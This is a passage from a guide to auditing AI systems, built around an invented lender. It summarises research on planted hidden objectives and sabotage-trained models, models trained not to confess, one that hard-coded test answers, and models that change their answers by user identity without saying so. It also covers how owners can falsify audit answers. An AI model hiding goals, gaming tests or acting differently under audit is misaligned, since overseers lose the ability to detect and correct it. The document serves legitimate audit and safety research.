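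This method can create situations that no real user has yet produced, but it tends to find the failures that the seeds suggest. The invented situations can also seem contrived, and a model that notices this may behave differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has the auditor criticise and rewrite its own scenarios. The rewriting made the scenarios more realistic for all four target models, which also remarked less often that they were being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from recordings of real programming sessions. The lender could similarly let an auditor model continue from real bank statements and loan officers' requests.

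### Comparing methods on planted flaws

An auditor who finds some problems doesn't know how many remain. To measure what a method misses, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the reward system used in training. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such a test is hard to repeat because human auditors can't take it again once they know the answer.

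AI agents can start each audit afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Access to the audited model's internals and a search of its training data were both key to success. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

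*AuditBench* extends the comparison to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used example replies that kept the secret, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

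The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models have since surpassed. It could always chat with the target and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of tool and target had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
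| The target continues raw text, writes the user's next message, or completes a reply that the agent has begun | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Begun reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

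The best tools needed no access to the model's internals, although an auditor with only a chat window could not use them. White-box tools, which do need that access, helped on the easiest targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The way the target model was trained affected the success rate more than most tools did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stricter training. On this second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

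A tool that reveals useful evidence on its own may still not help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons. First, agents may not use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, they never tried it. Second, a tool can distract them. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as other agents, and often pursued ideas from the summaries instead of looking for themselves. Third, agents may fail to interpret the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A white-box tool pointed to the format of programming tests, but the agents still asked general questions about coding.

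An auditor can miss a flaw through no fault of their own if the model doesn't reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* and found that only seven showed their planted behaviour both in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an unmodified model.

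*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool, Petri, that detected sabotage but summarised the evidence poorly. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who used its reports and read some of the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but Petri lost that evidence when it combined thousands of them. Auditors should therefore read the highest-scoring transcripts as well as the averages.

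Planted flaws can also test audits of conventional models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 copies with one flaw each. The flaw was a subgroup whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor whose effect was reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at some value of an input such as age. GPT-6 Astra, with only black-box access, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a kind that nobody had mentioned.

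GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that mattered little or didn't exist. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check, most of them because the problem was real but small. In 15% of the checked reports, the researchers couldn't find the problem in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. *AuditBench* doesn't measure this kind of error, because an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. A fair comparison of audit methods should count false alarms as well as flaws found.

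### Planted and natural flaws

Success on planted flaws may not predict success on natural ones, because researchers often plant flaws that are large or distinctive. For example, the shift in Liu and Yang's underestimated subgroups was big enough to turn a predicted risk of 20% into 8%. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. White-box tools still found some versions much more easily than others, and the training method that made detection easiest differed between quirks. One tool identified the quirk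 41% of the time in these models, but only 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Quirks mixed into a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how natural flaws arise, were usually among the hardest to find.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that realistic models are sometimes easier to audit, so results on planted flaws are not necessarily an upper limit on audit performance. Planting a flaw can damage a model's other abilities. Among 19 models with planted quirks, a white-box tool revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. In a second set of models, with planted medical biases, the relationship depended on the bias. Auditing revealed more about a racial bias in models that had stayed more accurate on medical questions, but less about a gender bias in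 models that had stayed better at conversation.

Some direct evidence on natural flaws comes from Anthropic's agents, which found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many natural flaws the agents missed, so these discoveries give no success rate. Planted flaws are therefore most useful for ruling methods out. If a method misses a strong planted flaw that the model clearly displays, an auditor shouldn't rely on it to find similar natural ones. A method that finds planted flaws is worth using, but its success rate probably won't carry over to natural ones.

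### From a discovery to a confirmed finding

A search over many groups will find gaps by chance. Suppose the lender's language model misreads exactly 10% of bank statements in every group, and an auditor examines 200 groups with 100 labelled statements each. On average, about eight groups will show an error rate of 16% or more, and about two will show 18% or more. If the auditor reports only those two, the lender may spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist.

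The auditor should instead restate each suspicion as a claim and test it on fresh data. Suppose one of the worst slices seems to contain people with several employers. The claim could be that the deployed version of the model, identified by its date, misreads at most 15% of statements showing income from three or more payers between July and December. The auditor then draws 300 new statements of this kind, whether or not the algorithm would have put them in the slice, and has the underwriter label them. If the model misreads 66 (22%), the 95% interval is 17% to 27% and the claim fails. If it misreads 33 (11%), the interval is 7% to 15%, and the original gap was probably due to chance.

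Checking 300 statements takes the underwriter 75 hours, so the auditor can test only a few suspected failures and should choose those that would do the most harm. If the auditor tests five, using a 1% significance level for each keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less, and the 66 errors would still refute the claim at that level.

Discoveries by AI agents need the same treatment. Treutlein and colleagues warn that Petri's absolute scores are meaningless because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately difficult mix of prompts. A transcript in which the model deceives a user proves that deception can happen but not that it is common. To find out whether it is, the auditor could define the behaviour, write new situations that resemble the lender's work, and compare the model with another. Anthropic's second agent already automates part of this by building tests for a behaviour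 that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it.

The kind of fresh data an auditor needs depends on what the auditor claims to have found. Liu and Yang could check reported flaws by querying the stroke models again, without patient outcomes. But GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight original models, such as two symptoms that together raised the predicted risk by more than their separate effects. Testing whether these relationships were true of patients required outcomes from people who had joined the trial later. Only 11% of them held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The researchers also tried first discarding relationships that failed the same test on the training data. Of the 103 that remained, 33% held, about the same share as for a simple statistical search.

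## What an audit can establish when owner or model may act differently for auditors

The methods so far assume that the auditor sees the same behaviour as everyone else. In *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a doctoral thesis on audits of providers that may deceive, Godinot calls an audit *manipulated* if the system answers at least one input differently for the auditor than for users. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it also covers accidents. Researchers have found, for example, that TikTok's interface for researchers left out some videos on its website.

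Other cases look less accidental. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed the scam advertisements that Japanese regulators' searches would have found, instead of filtering out scams systematically. Even if the owner is honest, an audit may not show how a language model treats other users, because the model may respond to signs of who is using it.

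### What a finite set of answers leaves open

Suppose a lender has 12 applicants, six from the north and six from the south. Its model approves four northern applicants and two southern ones, a gap of 33 percentage points in approval rates. The auditor asks about three applicants from each region and learns that the model approves two of the northern applicants and one of the southern ones.

If the model could take any form, the auditor learns nothing about the other six people from these six answers. The northern approval rate could be anywhere from 2/6 to 5/6 and the southern rate from 1/6 to 4/6, so the gap could be anything from 33 points in the south's favour to 67 points in the north's. The auditor's remaining uncertainty about the gap is therefore 100 points wide.

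Godinot proves a formula for this spread when the model can take any form:

spread = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

Here the auditor queries half of each group, so the spread is 2 − (½ + ½) = 1, or 100 points. Querying only 10% of each group would leave a spread of 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

This is consistent with ordinary sampling theory. With 500 random applicants from each region, the margin of error would be about six points, but that margin applies only to the model that answered the auditor. The spread covers every model the owner could use for everyone else, now or later, without contradicting an answer already given.

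### Choosing queries to shrink the spread

The auditor can do much better if the model has a simple form. Suppose the lender ranks the 12 applicants by income and approves everyone above a single cut-off. Only 13 such rules exist. Asking about someone in the middle of the ranking eliminates about half of them, and four well-chosen queries identify the rule. The auditor then knows all 12 decisions, so the spread is zero.

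Yan and Zhang proposed a general version of this method in 2022. At each step, the auditor picks the query that would leave the fewest further queries to make if it received the less helpful answer. Finding that query exactly is impractical, and the workable approximation requires the auditor to train many copies of the model.

Godinot proves that if a model can take any form, no method can beat random sampling. Each answer concerns only one person, so the spread depends on how many people the auditor asks about in each group, not on which ones. A similar result holds for models that can memorise any set of audit answers and stay accurate on other cases, as many large models can.

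Godinot also measured the spread for four types of model on three data sets, with the auditor querying 10% of the cases. The spread rose with the model's flexibility and came close to its maximum on two of the data sets. On the two larger data sets, the most accurate versions were fairly easy to audit. But the accuracy of the hardest versions to audit was usually less than one percentage point lower, so an owner would lose little accuracy by choosing one.

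Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much an owner could widen a gap after an audit. The gap can grow by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*, where *N* is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the owner reversed them, *B* is the number of queries and *s* is the size of the larger group. The employer in the earlier example selected 120 of 400 women and 200 of 500 men, so *N* is 120 selected women plus 300 rejected men, or 420. After 100 queries, the gap could still grow by at least 320/500, or 64 points, from 10 points to 74.

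Even this assumes that the auditor knows which 100 people to ask about. The bound also counts only changes that widen the gap in its original direction, so an auditor who queried all 420 people would still not rule out a large gap in women's favour.

In Verma and colleagues' experiments, chosen queries left less room for change than random ones, particularly for neural networks. This is compatible with Godinot's proof, because the networks they tested could not take every possible form and they chose queries using the model's confidence in each prediction, which an auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers doesn't have.

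### Updates that keep the audited property

One response is to require the owner's model to keep giving every answer it gave the auditor. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this can prevent almost any useful update, because Yan and Zhang's method uses enough queries to reconstruct the model. They propose that the owner tell the auditor which kinds of model it may switch to, such as neural networks or random forests. An update is allowed if it keeps the audited property within a tolerance ε of its original value. If that property is the difference in approval rates, an update that changes which applicants the lender approves would still qualify if the new model approved four northerners and two southerners.

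The *prospect class* is the set of planned models that meet this condition. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit finds all of them.

The number of labelled cases the auditor needs depends on how varied the planned models are. The usual measure of this variety is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases on which the models can produce every combination of yes and no. It is three for rules that divide a plane with a straight line, because they can produce all eight combinations on some set of three points but can't produce all sixteen on any set of four.

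Ajarra and Basu's *SP dimension* (for statistical parity) doesn't count differences that don't affect how the groups compare. With two women and one man, for example, it doesn't matter which of the two women the model approves. In their example, the eight combinations of approvals and rejections reduce to five, so the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. Five is also the number of possible gaps between the two groups' approval rates, but the paper's general formula doesn't always match the number of gaps. With one woman and one man, the formula gives two, although three gaps are possible.

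A weak audit needs at least on the order of SP/ε² cases, so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many. Their method needs at most on the order of

32 / (α(1 − α)ε²) × max{log(2/δ), 2 SP log(32*e*/ε²)}

cases, where α is the share of the sample from one group, δ is the accepted chance of failure and *e* is about 2.718. If self-employed people make up 5% of the sample, this limit is about five times as high as with an even split.

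For a finite list of *F* planned models, the limit is on the order of (18/ε²) log(8*F*/δ) cases. Taking the constants literally, with ε and δ both at 0.05, 1,000 models would require about 86,000 cases and a million models about 136,000. A much longer list therefore adds relatively few cases, but even the shorter list requires many. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of cases is enough.

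Ajarra and Basu tested the method on data about reoffending and student performance, replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 0.023 on the reoffending data and 0.008 on the student data. They describe these errors as below the tolerance of 0.005, which doesn't fit the figures. The method relies on the owner to label the cases honestly and describe its plans truthfully, so it can help manage updates by a cooperative owner but offers little protection against a dishonest one.

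### What labelled data add

An auditor who knows the correct answers can check whether the owner's answers are plausible as well as fair. Godinot proposes that a system pass only if its fairness gap is below the tolerance and its error rate is below a threshold. An owner who falsifies answers to close the gap will usually make some of them wrong.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled cases, half from each region. Without falsified answers, a model gets about 10% wrong, and the auditor rejects any system that gets more than 12% wrong. If every falsified answer replaces a correct one, the owner can falsify about 20 and still pass. Changing 20 answers among the 500 northerners can move the gap between regions by four percentage points, so the check limits manipulation but doesn't prevent it.

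The auditor must keep the labelled data private. Godinot proves that an owner who knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible can always pass both checks. The check also fails if the correct answers show no gap, because answers that look fair can then also be accurate.

Godinot simulated such audits on census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. Owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the number of labelled cases rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap they could hide fell to zero in only one of four combinations of task and model, the one for recognising whether a person was smiling. Owners could still hide a gap in judging "high cheekbones" and in both employment models. Godinot attributes the result for smiling to people agreeing on what a smile is, so that honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold.

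By this reasoning, labelled data would protect an audit of the lender's bank-statement reader better than an audit of its default model. An underwriter can usually tell whether a statement shows a regular income, but even an excellent model can't predict exactly which borrowers will default.

### Comparing audit answers with real use

The most direct safeguard is to compare what the auditor was told with what users received. The auditor can take real cases whose decisions are already known and hide them among the audit queries. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one falsified answer as

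1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)*ᵏ*,

where *n* is the number of queries, *m* the number of falsified answers and *k* the number of hidden checks. The factor *q* is the probability that the owner can't tell a check from the other queries. The table uses 400 queries, 200 for each group, and assumes that *q* is 1.

| Part of the gap the owner hides | Falsified answers needed | Chance of detection with 20 checks | Chance of detection with 60 checks |
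|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 5 points | 10 | 40% | 78% |
| 10 points | 20 | 64% | 95% |

Checks are therefore good at exposing large deceptions but often miss small ones. If the owner recognises half of the checks, the last figure falls from 95% to 78%.

The known decisions should come from a source the owner doesn't control, such as the letters applicants received. If the auditor has to use the owner's logs, the auditor should draw the sample, because standard statistical tests may not detect a biased selection by the owner. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as an update between the decision and the audit, or a language model's ordinary randomness. The auditor therefore needs the version records and a measure of normal variation before accusing anyone.

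Auditors who send unannounced queries through ordinary accounts don't need records. This method suits public chatbots better than lenders, whose identity checks may block invented applications. It also takes longer, because auditors have to spread out similar queries so that they look like ordinary use.

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to keep part of an announced audit secret. The owner first answers a much larger set of cases than the auditor needs. The auditor then retrieves only some of the answers by *private information retrieval*, an encrypted lookup that hides from the owner which answers the auditor reads. One version also lets the auditor verify that the owner hasn't changed any answers since giving them.

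The owner doesn't know which answers will count, so it would have to falsify many more of them to be confident of passing, which makes detection more likely. The method requires no change to the model and adds little computation beyond generating the extra answers. But it can't show by itself that the answers came from the model that serves users, so the auditor still needs the hidden checks.

### Proving which model answered

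An owner can provide stronger evidence with a cryptographic *commitment*, a short published fingerprint of the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the owner cannot change the committed data afterwards but can reveal chosen parts and prove that they match. A commitment fixes which model the owner has named, but it does not prove that this model produced a given answer.

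For that, the owner needs a proof of inference, which shows that the committed model produced this output from this input. A *zero-knowledge proof* does so without revealing the weights. The main obstacle is the computing required. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. Producing such a proof for each of the 864 bank statements in the earlier accuracy audit, one after another, would take 93 hours. Such delays may be acceptable for a yearly audit, but not for a chatbot whose users expect an immediate reply. The models that firms rent are also often much larger.

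The same paper proposes a lighter method that checks only a sample of the model's internal calculations. The owner can commit to a calculation in about 6 milliseconds, but the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. The method replaces cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how well the internal values of different computations can be told apart.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion parameters. It notes that the proofs apply to a converted copy of the model that uses simpler arithmetic, and that the commitment can't certify that the copy behaves like the original. The auditor should therefore test the committed copy, and the owner should serve that copy to users.

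Proofs for the auditor's queries alone don't show what users receive. The lender could commit to its full log of decisions each month, and the auditor could then pick a random sample for the lender to prove. A sample of 300 would very probably reveal a substitution that affected 1% of the decisions. Applicants would also need a way to check that their own decisions were in the log. The proof would have to cover the prompt and any filters, because changing either can alter a decision even if the weights stay the same.

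The secure hardware described earlier can give similar assurance with far less computing. But Godinot and colleagues note that the auditor has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the owner has to run the model on suitable machines.

### Models that adapt to the user

Even if all of these proofs succeed, users and auditors could still get different answers, because a single model can respond differently to different people. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce published evidence that frontier models do this. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks while varying the user's name, email address and occupation. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public.

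Compared with the general public, well-known AI figures received slightly more cautious answers:

| Measure | Average change for well-known AI figures |
|---|---|
| Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said | −1.4 percentage points |
| Claude's estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade for another answer, out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often Claude reasoned before stating its confidence in its own actions | +4.0 percentage points |

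Some individual effects were much larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points. On borderline harmful requests, it was suspicious 7.3 points less often. Suspicion was 14 points higher for another well-known researcher, so being recognised didn't always help the user. Outright refusals were about as common for well-known AI figures as for the public. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought this treatment, and think it is almost certainly an unintended result of training.

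The pattern also appears in models other than Claude. Askell's identity lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and in 16 the drop was statistically significant. A full repeat on another company's model, GLM-5.2, found similar average shifts in confidence and grades, but different people produced the largest effects.

Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably reveal that it changes its behaviour based on the user's identity. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their reasoning traces, although their behaviour still changed. GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

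The study is strong evidence that identity can affect a model's answers, but weaker evidence about how much it distorts audits. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks and Claude models that had shown effects in a pilot, so the average effects may be larger than usual. The pilot found no effect on some more objective tasks, such as judging whether a model had cheated. Most outcomes were also statements about behaviour, not performance in real work.

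An auditor can still take some easy precautions. Running the same test set under the auditor's own account and under several ordinary identities would measure how much the results differ. The lender's auditor could send test statements through the lender's normal software, so that the model receives the same prompt and account information as in daily use. Auditors who use a language model to grade answers should also remove names and employers from its context. Detailed grading instructions may help. In Transluce's tests, three of four sets of instructions closed the gap between identities, but the longest set did not.

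### Whether to sample real interactions

If a model may recognise a test, auditors could instead examine what it does in ordinary use. Krywko reports a disagreement about this in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that test environments can't be trusted alone and that auditors need a way to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking".

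Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, is not convinced by having people evaluate random interactions. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko.

Chiodo's argument is stronger for claims about what a system has been doing, such as its error rate last quarter. A random sample of real cases can support such a claim even if the model behaves differently in tests. Steinhardt's objection is stronger for rare or future dangers. If no user has yet asked an agent to move money between accounts, past conversations won't show what it would do. When a sample does show a failure, someone may already have been harmed.

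An auditor could combine the two kinds of evidence by drawing 300 real cases at random, with permission to use the personal data in them, and rerunning them in the test environment on the same version of the model. If the answers differ more often than they do between two ordinary runs, the auditor shouldn't treat results from that environment as evidence about real use. If they agree, the auditor has some reason to trust the environment for similar cases and can use it to try situations that haven't yet arisen. Agreement on the real cases doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way in those new situations, especially if they look artificial. Steinhardt says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem of models that adapt to the user without showing it.

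## What the evidence supports and how to report it

An audit can produce an estimate, a rejected claim, a demonstrated failure or a judgement. Each supports different statements about the system, and a report that presents one kind of result as another can mislead readers even if every figure is correct.

An estimate gives a quantity and its uncertainty, for example that the lender's language model misreads 10% of bank statements, plus or minus 2 percentage points. Readers can compare it with their own tolerance. An auditor rejects a claim when the evidence contradicts it too strongly for chance to be a plausible explanation. A rejection alone doesn't show how far the system is from complying, so the auditor should also report an estimate.

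One recorded failure is enough to refute a claim that the failure never happens but, like Petri's transcripts, it doesn't show how common the failure is.

A judgement that an organisation's controls are adequate depends on how an expert weighs mixed evidence. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither opinion has a margin of error, and another competent reviewer might disagree with both. Readers can assess such a judgement only if they can see the evidence and reasoning behind it.

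### Finding no gap and showing that the gap is small

An auditor who finds "no significant gap" may be testing a model that has no gap, or may have too few cases to detect one. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, because it starts by assuming that the gap is zero. An *equivalence test* starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the auditor needs enough evidence to reject that assumption before concluding that the gap is smaller.

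The lender claims that predicted and actual default rates differ by at most one percentage point. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one to show that the gap is below +1 point and the other to show that it is above −1 point. At the 5% level, both tests pass if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −1 and +1. If 4% of borrowers default, the standard error with n loans is √(0.04 × 0.96 / n), which is 0.80 points for 600 loans and 0.25 points for 6,000.

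| Loans | Measured gap (points) | 90% interval | Ordinary test: is there a gap? | Equivalence test: is it under one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.3 | −1.0 to 1.6 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 6,000 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | Not shown | Shown |
| 6,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Shown | Shown |
| 6,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Shown | Not shown |

With 600 loans, the lender could truthfully announce that an auditor found no significant gap, even though the data are compatible with a gap well above the tolerance. With 6,000 loans and a gap of 0.5 points, the predictions are measurably wrong but accurate enough to meet the claim. In the last row, the auditor can neither confirm nor reject the claim and should say so in the report.

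The lender's claim covers every region, so all six have to pass. This needs no correction for repeated testing, because a region that breaks the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. But the audit may fail to confirm a compliant lender's claim. With 6,000 loans per region and a true gap of 0.3 points everywhere, each region would have an 87% chance of passing, but all six would pass only 43% of the time. Raising the chance that all six pass to 80% would take about 9,300 loans per region.

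A similar calculation applies when an auditor finds no failures. If the underwriter checks 300 randomly chosen bank statements and finds no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 10,000 applications a month, up to 100 statements could still be misread each month.

An exploratory search gives no such limit. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which auditors evaluate a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. How reassuring that is depends on how hard the auditors looked and what their methods would have detected. Such a report is more useful if it states how often the methods found planted flaws.

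Accountants word their conclusions differently depending on the level of assurance they give. For "limited" assurance, they state that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. For "reasonable" assurance, which requires more work, they state that the accounts give a fair picture. AI auditors could do the same.

### What a usable report contains

| Item | What to state | What readers might wrongly assume without it |
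|---|---|---|
| Version and date | The model, threshold, prompt and filters tested, and when | That the result applies to the current system |
| Access | What the auditor asked for, received and was refused | That the auditor saw everything relevant |
| Sampling | How the auditor chose cases, and how many | That a search for failures measured their frequency |
| Tolerance | The limit, who set it, and whether they did so before seeing the results | That "passed" means the gap is zero |
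| Out of scope | Systems, groups and risks the auditor did not examine | That the whole organisation passed |
| Severity | Who each problem affects, how badly, and whether the harm can be undone | That the most certain finding is the most serious |
| Lapse conditions | The changes, and the latest date, after which nobody should rely on the result | That the result is permanent |

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for treating a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole. An auditor might examine a developer's flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent with many tools. A company may protect its public interface well but leave the stored weights exposed. Readers can spot such errors if the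 audit report lists what was out of scope.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. If details are sensitive, the public could receive a redacted version of the report, while the board and sometimes a regulator receive the full one.

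Severity needs a separate rating from certainty. For example, a half-point gap in predicted defaults may be beyond doubt but hardly matter. If a single transcript shows the language model revealing another customer's account details, that is serious even if the model never makes such a disclosure again.

### A model finding for the lender

The following invented finding concerns the claim about regional default rates.

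> **Finding 1, 15 September 2026.** The lender told its regulator that predicted and actual default rates differ by at most one percentage point in every region. This is false for loans that version 4 of its default model approved at the 8% threshold between January and June 2025. In the south, the model predicted that 3.5% of 6,000 borrowers would default within a year, and 5.4% did. The gap is 1.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.7, allowing for six regions). In each of the other five regions, an equivalence test at the 5% level showed a gap of less than one point. The lender set the one-point tolerance before the audit. The auditor used the records of all 36,000 approved loans and checked a random 300 against borrowers' own statements, which all matched. The lender refused access to the training data, so the auditor could not investigate the cause. The audit did not cover rejected applicants,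 the language model's accuracy or discrimination between groups. The severity is high because 324 southern borrowers defaulted instead of the predicted 210, and the lender is still using version 4 there. This finding should not be used to describe the current system after the lender changes the model, the threshold or the rules applied before scoring, or after the average predicted risk of southern borrowers moves more than half a point from 3.5%. In any case, it lapses on 30 June 2027.

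The auditor split the 5% allowance for false alarms equally among the six regions, so the interval for the south extends 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. The finding needs an interval even though the auditor used every loan, because the number of defaults in any half-year depends partly on chance.

The result will remain true of the 2025 loans, but it will become out of date as a description of the current system, for the reasons that Facchini's repeated audit of GPT-4.1 illustrates. The regulator still has to decide whether a lender with this problem has adequate controls, because that is a judgement and the auditor did not examine how the lender manages its models.

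### Records that must exist before the audit

The auditor could reach this finding only because the lender had stored each loan's original score. Running the old applications through the current software would produce new scores, which might not match the originals. An audit of past loans therefore depends on records the lender started keeping long before anyone asked for them.

| Later question | Record the lender needs |
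|---|---|
| Were predicted risks accurate? | Inputs, score, model version and threshold for each application, and the date of any default |
| Where does a gap in approvals arise? | The result of every stage, including rules that reject people before scoring |
| Do loan officers change the outcome? | The decision before and after any override, with the reason |
| Do groups receive different treatment? | Group membership, where the law allows it, stored apart from the model's inputs |
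| Which language model read the statement? | The prompt, settings and returned model name for each request |
| Did staff follow the release procedure? | Dated test results, approvals and objections |

The lender should keep these records for rejected applicants too, and keep them long enough for outcomes to become known and for an auditor to examine the records. It should also deposit a copy of the log, or a cryptographic commitment to it, with someone outside the firm.

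Developers seem to record little specifically for this kind of audit. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open projects on GitHub. These projects made 5,733 calls to responsible AI libraries, of which 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. Fairness measures were among those developers generally did not log.

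The projects already showed some interest in responsible AI, so others may log even less, although open code is a poor guide to what a regulated lender does. Foalem and colleagues recommend logging more measures, such as fairness between groups, but records of the underlying decisions are probably more useful to an outside auditor. An auditor can use them to compute any measure, including one that nobody had thought of at the time, but can't check a monthly impact ratio or break it down by region if only the ratio was stored.

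### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much an auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. A level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level and confidence | Time and access, each level adding to the one before | Can detect | Can miss |
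|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks. Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden training runs |
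| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; chips compromised before delivery |

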